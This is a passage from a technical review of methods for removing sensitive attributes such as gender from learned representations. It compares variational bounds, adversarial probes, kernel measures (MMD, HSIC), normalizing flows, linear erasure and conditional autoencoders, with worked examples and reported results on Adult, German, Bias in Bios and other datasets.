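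The decoder can also be useful in itself. Moyer and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits with the digit's identity as c. They could then encode a 4, for example, and decode it as a 7 in the same handwriting. Slant and stroke thickness usually carried over, but some styles did not, mostly between curved and straight digits.

### From a mixture to pairs of Gaussians

Both objectives contain KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)), which has no closed form because q(z) is a mixture over the whole dataset. Let x′ be another input drawn at random from the data, so that q(z) is the average of q(z|x′). Then

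KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)) = E[ln q(z|x)] − E[ln E_x′ q(z|x′)]

where the outer expectations run over codes drawn from q(z|x). The trouble is the logarithm of an average. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Swapping the two therefore subtracts too little and makes the right-hand side too large:

KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z)) ≤ E_x′ [KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x′))]

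The right-hand side is an average over pairs of inputs. For Gaussian encoders with independent coordinates, each pair has an exact formula,

½ Σ [ln(σ′²/σ²) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/σ′² − 1]

with the sum running over the coordinates of the code. A batch of b images has b² ordered pairs, so the cost is quadratic in batch size. The batches of 128 that Moyer and colleagues used have 16,384 pairs, and a batch of 1,000 would have a million. They reduce the calculation to matrix algebra, which makes it fast in practice. Their final formula shows a sum over the batch where the bound calls for an average, so a reader who implements it literally gives compression far more weight.

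To see how much the swap overstates I(z;x), take two equally likely inputs whose codes are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 2 apart. The KL divergence between these Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, or 2 nats. Of the four ordered pairs of inputs, two match an input with itself and contribute zero, so the average is 1 nat. The true I(z;x) is about 0.34 nats, and with only two inputs it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

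At a distance of 6, the codes hardly overlap and the true value rises to 0.69 nats, almost its maximum. The KL divergence between the two codes is 18 nats and the pairwise average is 9 nats, thirteen times the true value. The average grows with the square of the distance, while the true value has levelled off.

| Distance between means | True I(z;x) | Pairwise average | KL to a standard normal prior | Log-sum bound |
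|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.69 |

The fourth column is the ordinary KL term of a variational autoencoder, with the two means placed symmetrically around zero. It is also an upper bound on I(z;x), takes much less computation, and in this example is half as large as the pairwise average. The advantage of the pairwise average is that it doesn't depend on where the codes are centered. If both means moved ten units to the right, the KL to the prior would grow by 50 nats, while the pairwise average and the true value would stay the same.

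The last column comes from Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*. They use the same pairwise divergences but combine them differently, as

−E_x ln E_x′ exp(−KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x′)))

Distant pairs contribute almost nothing to the inner average, so the bound levels off as the true value does. With N equally likely inputs, the bound never exceeds ln N. Kolchinsky and Tracey also prove that it becomes exact when the codes form tight, well-separated clusters, which is where the simple average is least accurate.

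On a training batch of 128 images, the tighter formula cannot exceed ln 128, or 4.85 nats, however much information the codes carry about the full dataset, so it may no longer be an upper bound on that information. The simple average has no such ceiling. Apart from the pairs that match an image with itself, its value on a batch is an unbiased estimate of its value on the full dataset.

*CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) derives the same quantity differently. It defines an upper bound on mutual information as the average log-probability of matched pairs minus that of randomly mismatched pairs. For a known encoder q(z|x), this bound equals the pairwise average. The paper proves that the bound is tight only when the two variables are independent, so the pairwise average overstates I(z;x) whenever the code carries any information about x.

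A loose bound can still be a good training signal. When two codes are a distance of 6 apart, moving them slightly closer barely changes the true information, so its gradient is close to zero, but the pairwise average falls by about 3 nats per unit of distance. This penalty therefore pulls hardest on distant codes, where an adversary's reversed gradient nearly vanishes. However, it pulls on all distant codes, including those that are far apart for reasons unrelated to c, and only the reconstruction term counteracts this.

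### Bounding I(z;c) directly

Other researchers apply the CLUB bound directly to z and c, which removes the need for a decoder. *FairEnc* (2026), a model that detects glaucoma from images and text, uses CLUB because an upper bound, unlike a lower bound, guarantees a maximum for the mutual information between z and c.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because this version requires the distribution of codes for each value of c, which is no easier to compute than q(z). Cheng and colleagues approximate it with a neural network and acknowledge that the result may then not be an upper bound. They prove that it either is still an upper bound or differs from the true value by no more than the network's error, measured as a KL divergence. The network has to be refitted as the encoder changes at every step, which is also the weak point of an adversary. The decoder in Moyer and colleagues' bound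 has to be refitted too, but a poor fit only makes that bound looser.

### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) had already given c to the decoder. It modelled each input as generated from the unwanted variable c and a code z for everything else, with the two independent under the prior. Louizos and colleagues argued that this design encourages the encoder to keep c out of z, but they had no bound on I(z;c) to explain why. Moyer later credited the model's success to its combination of compression and conditional reconstruction.

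Their encoder also receives c, so it is q(z|x,c) instead of q(z|x). A hospital using it would have to supply the sex of every new patient. Giving the encoder c also breaks the first step of the derivation above, because the X-ray alone no longer determines the distribution of the code.

Louizos and colleagues found two problems when c and y are related. Training without labels could produce codes that were useless for the task, so they added a second layer of latent variables that ties the code to y. But the label could then bring information about c back into the code, so they also added a penalty on differences between the code distributions of different groups, measured by the kernel distance MMD (maximum mean discrepancy).

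Wang and colleagues object that this penalty does not extend readily to continuous variables or to variables with more than two values. The objection is too strong for variables with several values, because Louizos and colleagues handle these by comparing each group's codes with the pooled codes, and they tested this on photographs with five lighting conditions. A continuous c remains a problem because it has no groups to compare.

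They measured leakage with two probes, a logistic regression and a random forest, which can detect nonlinear patterns. On hospital records from 147,473 patients, with age as c, both probes beat chance without the MMD penalty, but only the random forest did with it. On the face photographs that Xie and colleagues also used, the random forest identified the lighting only 44% of the time, while the logistic regression, nominally the weaker probe, identified it 57% of the time. Either probe alone would therefore have understated the leakage on one of the two datasets.

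On Amazon reviews, where c is the type of product, the model beat the published results of Ganin and colleagues' adversarial network on nine of twelve transfers. The probes identified the product type 53% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Louizos and colleagues add that removing this information completely did not guarantee better predictions.

### The 2018 experiment

Moyer and colleagues compared their supervised method with the Variational Fair Autoencoder and with the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues on two standard datasets. Adult contains census records for 45,222 people. The task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, and c is gender. German contains financial records for 1,000 people. The task is to predict whether a person's credit is good, and c is age, split into two groups.

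Each method produced codes of 30 numbers. Moyer and colleagues used encoders with one hidden layer, as in the earlier papers. They then trained new probes on the finished codes, even for the method that already had an adversary. The four probes had from zero hidden layers (logistic regression) to three, with 64 units per layer. The table gives accuracies on held-out people, where lower is better for c and higher is better for y.

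| | Adult: gender (c) | Adult: income (y) | German: age (c) | German: credit (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 0.675 | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.717 | 0.720 |
| Adversarial method | 0.888 | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Variational penalty | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.698 | 0.710 |

On Adult, the variational penalty cut leakage to about half that of the other two methods without losing accuracy on income, and its leakage was the lowest under all four probes. But none of the three methods came close to making the codes independent of gender. With the variational penalty, a probe still identified gender 77.6% of the time, ten points above the majority rate. By Fano's inequality, which uses a classifier's error rate to bound the remaining uncertainty, these codes contain at least 0.10 nats of information about gender. The minimum is 0.27 for the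 Variational Fair Autoencoder and 0.28 for the adversarial method.

The German data provide much less evidence. Two of the probes did worse than always guessing the larger age group, and the adversarial method's codes predicted credit no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The dataset has only 1,000 people, so differences of two or three points between methods mean little. Moyer and colleagues call the methods roughly equivalent on this dataset.

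### Disputed baselines and later corrections

Xie and colleagues reported that a classifier could barely beat the majority rate on codes from their method or from the Variational Fair Autoencoder. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce this for either method. In their runs, the adversarial encoder got stuck in local minima. A new probe easily predicted gender, even though the adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted it badly.

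The choice of probe probably explains much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues measured leakage only with a logistic regression, whereas Moyer and colleagues also used deeper networks and suspected that they had "inadvertently built a stronger adversary". When Moyer and colleagues used a logistic regression, they reproduced the leakage that Louizos and colleagues had reported. Training also differed, with Xie and colleagues using batches of 16 instead of 128.

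It is unclear even which variable c represents in these papers. Xie and colleagues and Louizos and colleagues both name age as the sensitive variable on Adult and gender on German, the reverse of what Moyer and colleagues used. Moyer and colleagues point out that both papers cite an earlier study for their set-up, and that this study specifies gender for Adult. The majority rate of 0.675 fits gender, since about two-thirds of the people in Adult are men.

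Moyer and colleagues have corrected their 2018 results since publication. They first reported a leakage of 0.675 for their own method on Adult, exactly the majority rate, which would have suggested complete removal. The corrected figure is 0.776. In the revised paper, they thank Umang Gupta for finding an error in the Gaussian approximation and Ishaan Gulrajani for finding a bug in the evaluation code. They also say that early versions of the adversarial baseline had failed to converge, and that fixing this slightly improved its performance. The ranking on Adult did not change, but it now supports a weaker claim.

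A later adversarial method had better reported results. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) includes the variational penalty among its baselines and reports a leakage of 0.67 on Adult for its own codes, equal to the majority rate. The failure of one adversarial baseline in 2018 therefore does not show that adversarial training fails in general.

The discussion section of the 2018 paper is milder about adversarial training than its abstract. Moyer and colleagues accept that an ideal adversary would perform as well as their bound, and that adversarial training is not always worse in practice. An adversary may be easier to train in some cases, and can be trained with techniques from research on generative adversarial networks. They also suggest training the adversary for longer, so that it stays closer to optimal. In his tutorial, Moyer advises readers to always try an adversary.

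The three conference reviewers of Moyer and colleagues' paper disagreed about its value, though two thought its title was misleading. One found no original ideas in it, because variational approximations of mutual information were already well established. Another called the derivation elegant but found the German results unconvincing. The third raised the most substantive objection, that the reliance on Gaussian encoders was the paper's biggest drawback. The objection applies to the pairwise approximation but not to the bound itself, which holds for any noise. An encoder with non-Gaussian noise would need another way to compute or bound the compression term.

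### Fairness by compression alone

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, drop the explicit penalty on c altogether. They want codes that, together with c, retain as much information as possible about x, while I(z;c) stays small. With γ as the weight on I(z;c), the identity behind Moyer and colleagues' bound turns this goal into

maximise (1 + γ) I(x; z,c) − γ I(z;x)

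where I(x; z,c) is what the code and c together reveal about the input. I(z;c) has disappeared from the formula. If the encoder adds no noise, I(z;x) is simply the entropy of the code, and the training loss becomes

−E[ln p(x|z,c)] + β H(z), with β = γ/(1 + γ)

In the example with two facts, an empty code has a loss of 0.69, a code that holds only the state of the lung has a loss of 0.69β, and a code that holds both facts has a loss of 1.39β. For any β between 0 and 1, the best code keeps the state of the lung and drops the sex. Above 1, the empty code has the lowest loss. Unlike the λ of the autoencoder above, β directly changes the balance between compression and reconstruction.

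To control H(z), Gitiaux and Rangwala make the code a string of bits. The encoder outputs numbers between 0 and 1 and rounds them, and training uses a smooth substitute for the rounding to compute gradients. A second network predicts each bit from the ones before it, and its average loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the code. Making the bits easier to predict also lowers the encoder's loss, so both networks are trained towards the same goal.

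They tested this on Adult, criminal records, health insurance data and synthetic images of simple shapes. The sensitive variables were harder than a single binary one. On Adult, for example, c combined gender and race into ten categories. To measure leakage, they froze the codes after training, trained several classifiers to predict c and recorded the best accuracy. Compression reduced leakage on all four datasets, whether it came from binary codes or from the noise of a beta-VAE whose decoder received c. Binary codes gave a better trade-off between leakage and task accuracy on the criminal records and the shapes, and a similar one on the other two datasets. Binary codes also matched or beat methods that penalise dependence on c directly, including an adversary and the Variational Fair Autoencoder.

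Wang and colleagues had found that giving c to the decoder did not achieve sufficient invariance in their experiments. This is compatible with Gitiaux and Rangwala's result, which shows that leakage falls as compression increases, but not that any particular amount of compression removes c. On Adult, stronger compression brought women's codes 30% closer to those of their nearest male neighbours, after adjusting for the overall spread of the codes. A similar measure for people with different incomes fell by only 8%. The theory predicts this selective loss, but the loss is only partial.

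The relation between compression and leakage was also noisy. Gitiaux and Rangwala trained each model 50 times at every setting. On the Adult and criminal records datasets, codes with similar bit rates leaked noticeably different amounts. They attribute this to small test sets, of 3,256 and 617 people. Whatever the cause, a user cannot rely on the theory to choose a bit rate that will give a particular level of leakage.

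## The case for kernel distances, exact densities and coarse codes

A weak adversary understates leakage, and the variational bound can overstate it many times over. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, object to relying on either and compute the mutual information between single neurons and c directly. Other researchers measure dependence with a fixed kernel formula, or build encoders whose output density they can calculate. If one of these measurements is accurate enough, neither an adversary nor a loose bound is needed. However, the supporting theorems mostly describe the whole population, while training uses batches of a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

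### Comparing groups with a kernel

A kernel k(z,z′) scores how similar two codes are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), equals 1 for identical codes and falls almost to 0 when they are several widths σ apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Louizos and colleagues added to their autoencoder, compares similarity within groups to similarity across them:

MMD² = E[k(w,w′)] + E[k(m,m′)] − 2E[k(w,m)]

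Here w and w′ are the codes of two randomly chosen women, and m and m′ those of two randomly chosen men. MMD is also the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any function in a certain smooth family can produce. That function acts as the adversary, but it has a closed form, so it needs no training.

The kernel determines whether MMD detects every difference between two distributions. Suppose women's codes are −1 or 1 with equal probability and every man's code is 0. With the linear kernel k(z,z′) = zz′, MMD² is the squared difference between the group means, which is 0. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.35. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

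The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also works for a continuous c, because it uses a second kernel, l, for the values of c:

HSIC = E[k(z,z′) l(c,c′)] + E[k(z,z′)] E[l(c,c′)] − 2E[k(z,z′) l(c,c″)]

The primes mark three patients drawn independently. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains HSIC as an extension of covariance. Covariance detects only linear relationships, whereas HSIC adds up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of z and of c. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero exactly when z and c are independent.

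If c is binary and l is 1 when two patients have the same value of c and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD², where p is the share of patients in one group. The multiplier is 1/8 for groups of equal size but only 0.0002 if one group makes up 1% of the patients, so an HSIC penalty gives small groups very little weight.

### What a batch can show

On a batch of n patients, the usual estimate is

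(1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where K and L are n × n tables of kernel values and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. This estimate is biased upwards. If z and c are independent and both kernels average 0.5 over random pairs, it still comes out at about 0.25/n, or 0.002 for a batch of 128 and 0.000015 for a batch of 16,384.

Large batches need a lot of memory because the tables grow with n². *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a batch size of 16,384, at which one table has about 270 million entries and takes up a gigabyte. Like Akbari and colleagues, Simai and colleagues replace the exact kernel with thousands of random features, so that memory grows only in proportion to n. They found no consistent difference in results between the two versions. But the guarantee of independence applies only to the exact kernel, because any fixed, finite set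 of features has the same averages for some pairs of different distributions.

The user also has to choose the kernel width σ. A wide kernel blurs fine differences between groups, and a narrow one responds to chance differences within a batch. Akbari and colleagues found that narrower kernels led to more aggressive erasure, which they attribute to spurious dependencies, but their results held over a broad range of widths.

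A low HSIC does not cap I(z;c). Suppose every woman's code is 0 and every man's is 1. With σ = 1, MMD² is 0.79. Dividing all the codes by ten reduces it to 0.01, but the codes still reveal each patient's sex and I(z;c) is still 0.69 nats. Simai and colleagues use this kind of shrinking to prove that no formula converts HSIC into mutual information. To keep the encoder from lowering these measures by shrinking the codes, both teams normalise the codes and set σ from the typical distance between them.

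Codes that are far apart cause the opposite problem. If the two groups are six kernel widths apart, MMD² is almost at its maximum of 2, and moving them slightly closer lowers it by only about 0.0000002 per unit of distance. The gradient vanishes, as it does with an adversary that is nearly always right.

### Mixtures of posteriors instead of a kernel

Foster, Vezér and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Mixture of Posteriors for Counterfactual Inference, Data Integration and Fairness*, criticise MMD for its weak gradients and for needing a separately tuned kernel. Their own penalty, CoMP, uses only the densities that a noisy encoder already supplies. For a batch of B examples it is

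(1/B) Σᵢ ln [ average of q(zᵢ|xⱼ) over i's own group / average of q(zᵢ|xⱼ) over the other groups ]

where q(zᵢ|xⱼ) is the density that the encoder gives to code zᵢ when the input is xⱼ. The penalty is high when women's codes lie where other women's codes are common and men's are rare.

Foster and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is at least

Σ p(c) KL(q(z|c) ‖ q(z|not c))

where "not c" pools all the other groups. Since the KL divergence is convex, this sum is never smaller than I(z;c). CoMP is therefore an upper bound on I(z;c) that contains no decoder and no unknown constant. But it is an upper bound only on average over batches, so the value on a single batch can be too low, and it becomes exact only as the batch grows without limit. As in the Variational Fair Autoencoder, the encoder also needs c as an input.

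On gene-expression profiles from tumours and laboratory cell lines, a score for separation between the two sources was 0.023 with CoMP and 0.096 with an MMD-based autoencoder. The two methods' codes identified the type of cancer about equally well, at 57.9% and 58.5%.

On the Adult census data, a classifier predicted gender from CoMP codes with 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the majority gender. But Foster and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score, which is 0 when groups mix completely, only fell from 0.786 for the original data to 0.451 for these codes. This contradicts their description of the representation as fully independent of gender.

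The same experiment shows why it matters which codes a hospital releases. For the Variational Fair Autoencoder, the published accuracy for predicting gender from randomly sampled codes was 68.0%. For Foster and colleagues' own implementation, tested on the mean of each q(z|x,c), it was 78.9%. The gap may come partly from differences between the two implementations and partly from the sampling noise, which gives no protection if the hospital releases the means.

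### Invertible encoders with known densities

If the hospital could calculate the density of women's codes and of men's codes, the best possible adversary would need no training. It would choose the group with the higher density at each code. The hospital cannot calculate these densities for an ordinary network, because many inputs can lead to the same code.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, therefore use a normalizing flow, a network made of invertible steps. Each code has exactly one input behind it, and the change-of-variables formula gives its density:

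ln p_Z(z) = ln p(f⁻¹(z)) + ln |det ∂f⁻¹(z)/∂z|

The first term is the log-density of the input that f turns into z, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around that input.

A single invertible encoder preserves all information about c, so Balunović and colleagues train two, one per group. Each code could then have come from a woman's record or a man's, and it conceals the patient's sex if both are equally likely. In their toy example, one group's points cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). Reflecting the second group through the origin places it exactly on top of the first without losing the task label, but adversarial training rarely found such a solution in 100 runs. As with CoMP, the encoder can only be used on patients whose c is known.

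Let Δ be the best adversary's score on Madras and colleagues' measure, where guessing the group scores 0 and always identifying it scores 1. If the groups are equally large, no classifier can identify the group correctly more than (1 + Δ)/2 of the time. Since Δ is not differentiable, Balunović and colleagues train the encoders to reduce the KL divergences between the two groups' codes and calculate Δ after training.

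On Adult, this limited any adversary's accuracy to 61.12%, and the strongest attack they tried reached 59.56%. They did not need a trained flow because the columns they kept were all categorical. For such data, ranking each group's records by probability and giving records of equal rank the same code minimizes Δ. To keep the codes useful, they can also match only records with the same predicted label, and they choose between the two matchings at random.

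A known Δ can still be large. On a dataset of crime rates in American communities, their most heavily penalised model had a Δ of 0.23, so the best adversary could still guess correctly up to 61.5% of the time.

The limit depends entirely on the input densities, which Balunović and colleagues assume are known in their proof but had to estimate in their experiments. They show that if each group's estimate is within ε/2 of the true density in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the true Δ exceeds the calculated one by at most ε. But they acknowledge that ε is often impossible to compute.

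Sampling error is much easier to control. By their formula, about 9,700 samples from each group are enough to keep it below 0.03 with 95% confidence, and a density model can generate any number of samples. But more samples do not correct errors in the density model, so in practice the evidence for the limit is that the attacks they tried stayed below it.

Balunović and colleagues also had to simplify the data to make density estimation feasible. They cut the crime data from 128 columns to 6. On a set of health insurance records, dropping columns lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1% before any encoding. An X-ray has thousands of pixels and no obvious columns to drop. They warn that the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data.

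### Counting with binary neurons

Gitiaux and Rangwala used strings of bits to limit the total information in a code. Cerrato and colleagues use them to measure information about c. Each neuron in one layer of their network outputs 1 with a probability that depends on the input, and 0 otherwise. For a single neuron,

I(zᵢ;c) = H(zᵢ) − H(zᵢ|c)

and both entropies follow from how often the neuron outputs 1 in each group. This calculation is exact for the batch, and because it involves only one proportion per group, a few hundred patients give a reasonable estimate for the population.

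Part of their motivation is that mutual information is infinite or meaningless in an ordinary network without noise. That is a problem for I(z;x), but not for I(z;c) when c is binary.

The difficulty is in going from one neuron to the whole layer. Their first method minimises the sum of I(zᵢ;c) over the neurons, relying on a lemma that this sum is never smaller than I(z;c). The lemma is false in general. Suppose two neurons each output 1 half the time, independently, and the women are the patients for whom the two outputs differ. Each neuron alone carries no information about sex, so the sum is zero, but the two together determine sex. The proof assumes that a difference of total correlations cannot be negative, and in this example it is −0.69 nats. The lemma holds if the neurons are independent of one another within each group.

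Their second method avoids this problem by counting how often each complete pattern of outputs occurs in each group. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns and thirty have more than a billion. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the layer's width. Their best model of this type on Adult had layers of 50 neurons and batches of 228 people. If every person in a batch has a different pattern, the estimate of I(z;c) equals H(c), even if the code is unrelated to gender. The estimate becomes informative only when many people share a pattern.

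Both methods nevertheless did well in experiments. On criminal records, increasing the weight on the first method's penalty consistently made predictions fairer (a correlation of 0.92), whereas an adversarial classifier showed little relation between weight and performance. Another experiment used handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit 99.5% of the time in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 72.1%, and the neuron-by-neuron penalty raised this to 90.6%. That method's codes were less invariant than the counting method's on the criminal records, where a random forest recovered ethnicity from them more easily, as one would expect if some of the information lay in combinations of neurons.

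### Linear erasure in closed form

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, requires no gradient descent. It calculates the smallest change to the codes, in mean squared distance, that leaves them uncorrelated with c. For a binary c such as sex, it projects out a single direction, after which women's and men's codes have the same mean.

If the codes have the same mean in both groups, any linear function of them also has the same average in both groups. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing the function's outputs with that average can't increase the expected loss. So no linear predictor of c has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

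The guarantee covers only linear classifiers evaluated with a convex loss, which is narrower than the phrase "linear erasure" suggests. Suppose every man's code is 0, while 90% of women have the code −1 and the other 10% have 9. Both means are 0, so a logistic regression can't use the code to predict sex. Yet the linear rule "woman if the code is below −0.5" is right 95% of the time when the groups are equally large. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because accuracy isn't a convex loss. It also doesn't cover nonlinear probes, which is why a small neural network could still identify sex almost perfectly after Askari and Golnari's linear erasure. The means match exactly only in the data used to compute the projection.

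Earlier kernel methods tried to extend linear erasure by mapping the codes into a kernel's feature space and erasing there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against adversaries that are linear in the same feature space.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, works on the representations of a language model that is already trained. It alternates between two steps. First, an encoder learns to minimise

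HSIC(z,c) − τ HSIC(z,x)

with further terms that reward dependence on the encoder's current input and, if labels are available, on y. The second step solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the new codes that vary as closely as possible with the original representation while having no covariance with c. Their outputs become the input to the next encoder, and the cycle repeats until probes can barely beat chance.

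They tested Obliviator on short biographies, with gender as c, and on tweets, with dialect as a stand-in for race. The best earlier methods, including an adversarial one, left probes 8 to 14 points above chance, whereas Obliviator brought them close to chance on every dataset.

An HSIC penalty can also leave information in the codes that neural-network probes miss. When Akbari and colleagues trained one powerful encoder on the same loss, without the repeated steps, neural-network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel was right about 80% of the time. After they reduced the dimension of the codes, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The original codes had contained the information in a form that made the probes hard to train.

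Skewed samples are also a problem. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, the codes still predicted sentiment with 74.5% accuracy with race accuracy down to 55%. With an 80–20 split, sentiment accuracy was only 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC, but even a perfect estimate would have forced the encoder to discard some information about sentiment, because dialect and sentiment are strongly related in the skewed sample.

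HSIC is zero only at independence, but the theory doesn't establish whether training reaches that point. Akbari and colleagues describe guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

### The conditional decoder returns

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues combined an HSIC penalty with the conditional decoder that Louizos and colleagues and Moyer and colleagues had used. Their encoder has no noise, and their loss is

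average of ‖x − d(z,c)‖² + λ HSIC(z,c)

where d is the decoder. The HSIC term replaces the variational penalty, so the encoder no longer has to compress everything in order to push c out. In exchange, they give up the upper bound on I(z;c). For continuous data and a code without noise, I(z;x) is generally infinite, and Moyer and colleagues' bound is then infinite too.

Simai and colleagues keep the decoder because they think Obliviator preserves the wrong thing. A high HSIC(z,x) may only mean that the codes suit the kernel, whereas good reconstruction shows that the information is still there. The argument follows from the identity behind the variational bound. Setting I(z;c) to zero in it gives

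I(z;x) = H(x|c) − H(x|z,c)

Among codes that are independent of c, the most informative are therefore those from which, together with c, a decoder can best rebuild x.

Their main theorem assumes that each input is x = f(u,c), where u stands for everything about the input other than c. The function f never gives the same x for two different pairs of u and c, u is independent of c, and all the variables are discrete. If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of c, then

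I(z;x) = H(x|c) = H(u)

and no other noise-free code that is independent of c holds more information about x. The proof takes two steps. Perfect reconstruction makes H(x|z,c) zero, and once c is fixed, x and u determine each other.

Simai and colleagues call such a code perfectly guarded against nonlinear classifiers. This protection comes from the assumption that z is independent of c, and the theorem adds only that nothing else is lost. They also prove that if reconstruction is imperfect but the error is small, u is still nearly recoverable from z and c, provided that small changes in x correspond to small changes in u. They don't prove a similar result for imperfect independence, which would limit leakage when HSIC is small. They acknowledge that training may not reach the ideal conditions.

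The assumption that u and c are independent fails whenever a disease is more common in one sex. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually increased the dependence between c and one of three hidden coordinates. As the dependence grew, the codes lost more of that coordinate but kept the other two, while a probe's accuracy stayed near chance.

Their main test was Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies of people in 28 professions, 53.7% of whom are men. They trained the autoencoder on the frozen representations of four language models without using the profession labels. The table compares their codes with Obliviator's at about the same gender accuracy. The range for Obliviator runs from its version without profession labels to its version with them.

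| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, conditional autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The advantage in profession accuracy is large and appears with all four models. The LLaMA codes still leaked gender, with probe accuracy nine points above the majority rate. The figures come from the best of five training runs, chosen for high profession accuracy and low gender accuracy, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. Simai and colleagues made the probing fairly demanding by training each neural probe three times and keeping the highest gender accuracy. On the BERT codes, they also tried a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which found at most about three points of leakage.

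They also tested independence directly, on the tweets, by comparing the exact HSIC on held-out data with its values after 500 shuffles of c. If z and c were independent, a test at the 5% level would reject independence in about one of 20 samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, it rejected in none of the 20. With 5,000, it rejected in 13 of 20 samples on one task and 10 of 20 on the other. HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67 compared with the original representations, but the codes still depended on dialect, and samples of 1,000 tweets were too small to detect this dependence.

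## Whether a beaten adversary shows that the information is gone

An adversary that can only guess patients' sex may have failed because the codes no longer depend on sex, or because this network could not find the dependence. Its loss is close to ln 2 either way. Moyer and colleagues encountered the second case in 2018, when new probes recovered gender from codes on which their own adversary had failed. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, consider this a fundamental problem of adversarial training. Klein and Nabi instead attribute it to details such as networks learning at different speeds, and try to fix those details.

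### A floor without a ceiling

The adversary's bound, H(c) − L_c, is a lower bound on I(z;c). If it is 0.01 nats, the true value for a balanced binary variable could be anything from 0.01 to 0.69. A better adversary can raise the lower bound, but training more adversaries never gives an upper bound. The encoder can also reduce the lower bound without removing c. Gupta and colleagues add that most methods train the adversary for only one or a few gradient steps at a time, so the bound is lower than it could be.

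A ceiling on the information a code carries about c would apply to every classifier, including those nobody has tried. By Gupta and colleagues' theorem, it would also limit the gap in positive rates between groups. Earlier papers had relied on the fact that processing a code never adds information about c, which does not directly limit that gap. The proof is looser than necessary because it limits the gap to twice the total variation distance between the groups' codes, although the gap can never exceed the distance itself. With a ceiling of 0.01 nats and groups of equal size, the theorem allows a gap of about 28 percentage points, while Pinsker's inequality allows only 14.

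Gupta and colleagues start from the identity behind Moyer and colleagues' bound, I(z;c) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|c), but replace the decoder with a network that scores how well a code matches its own input, compared with the codes of other people in the same group. The score gives a lower bound on I(z;x|c), and therefore an upper bound on I(z;c) that they can compute because it doesn't include the unknown constant H(x|c).

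This ceiling is too high for codes that hold more than ln M of information about the input, where M is the number of codes compared, because the score cannot exceed ln M. In their main experiments, Gupta and colleagues also gave the score double weight because this worked better, so they were minimising a bound on I(z;c) − I(z;x|c), which can be low even when the codes leak information about c.

### Recovering c by rescaling

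Gupta and colleagues tested two adversarial methods on the Adult census data: Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy method and Adversarial Forgetting, which uses a second encoder to learn a mask over the code. Neither adds noise to its codes. A new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary could not predict gender from the codes at all. Gupta and colleagues then standardised the codes by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The same classifier predicted gender easily when trained on the standardised codes.

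Standardising is a routine first step in machine learning, so a developer could accidentally undo the protection. Some of the codes led to a larger gap in positive rates than a network trained without a fairness constraint.

Balunović and colleagues reproduced the result and also attacked the method of Madras and colleagues with a larger network. The table shows how often a classifier identified gender. Chance is presumably 50%, because otherwise the 61% ceiling they calculated for their own codes would be below the majority rate.

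| Method | Adversaries like the one in training | Attack from outside | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 50.0% | 85.2% | rescaling |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% | rescaling |
| Madras and colleagues | 72.1% | 84.6% | larger network |

Only the first row clearly shows a beaten adversary. The adversary in the last row identified gender 72% of the time with just a single hidden layer of eight neurons, so those codes would not have seemed safe to anyone.

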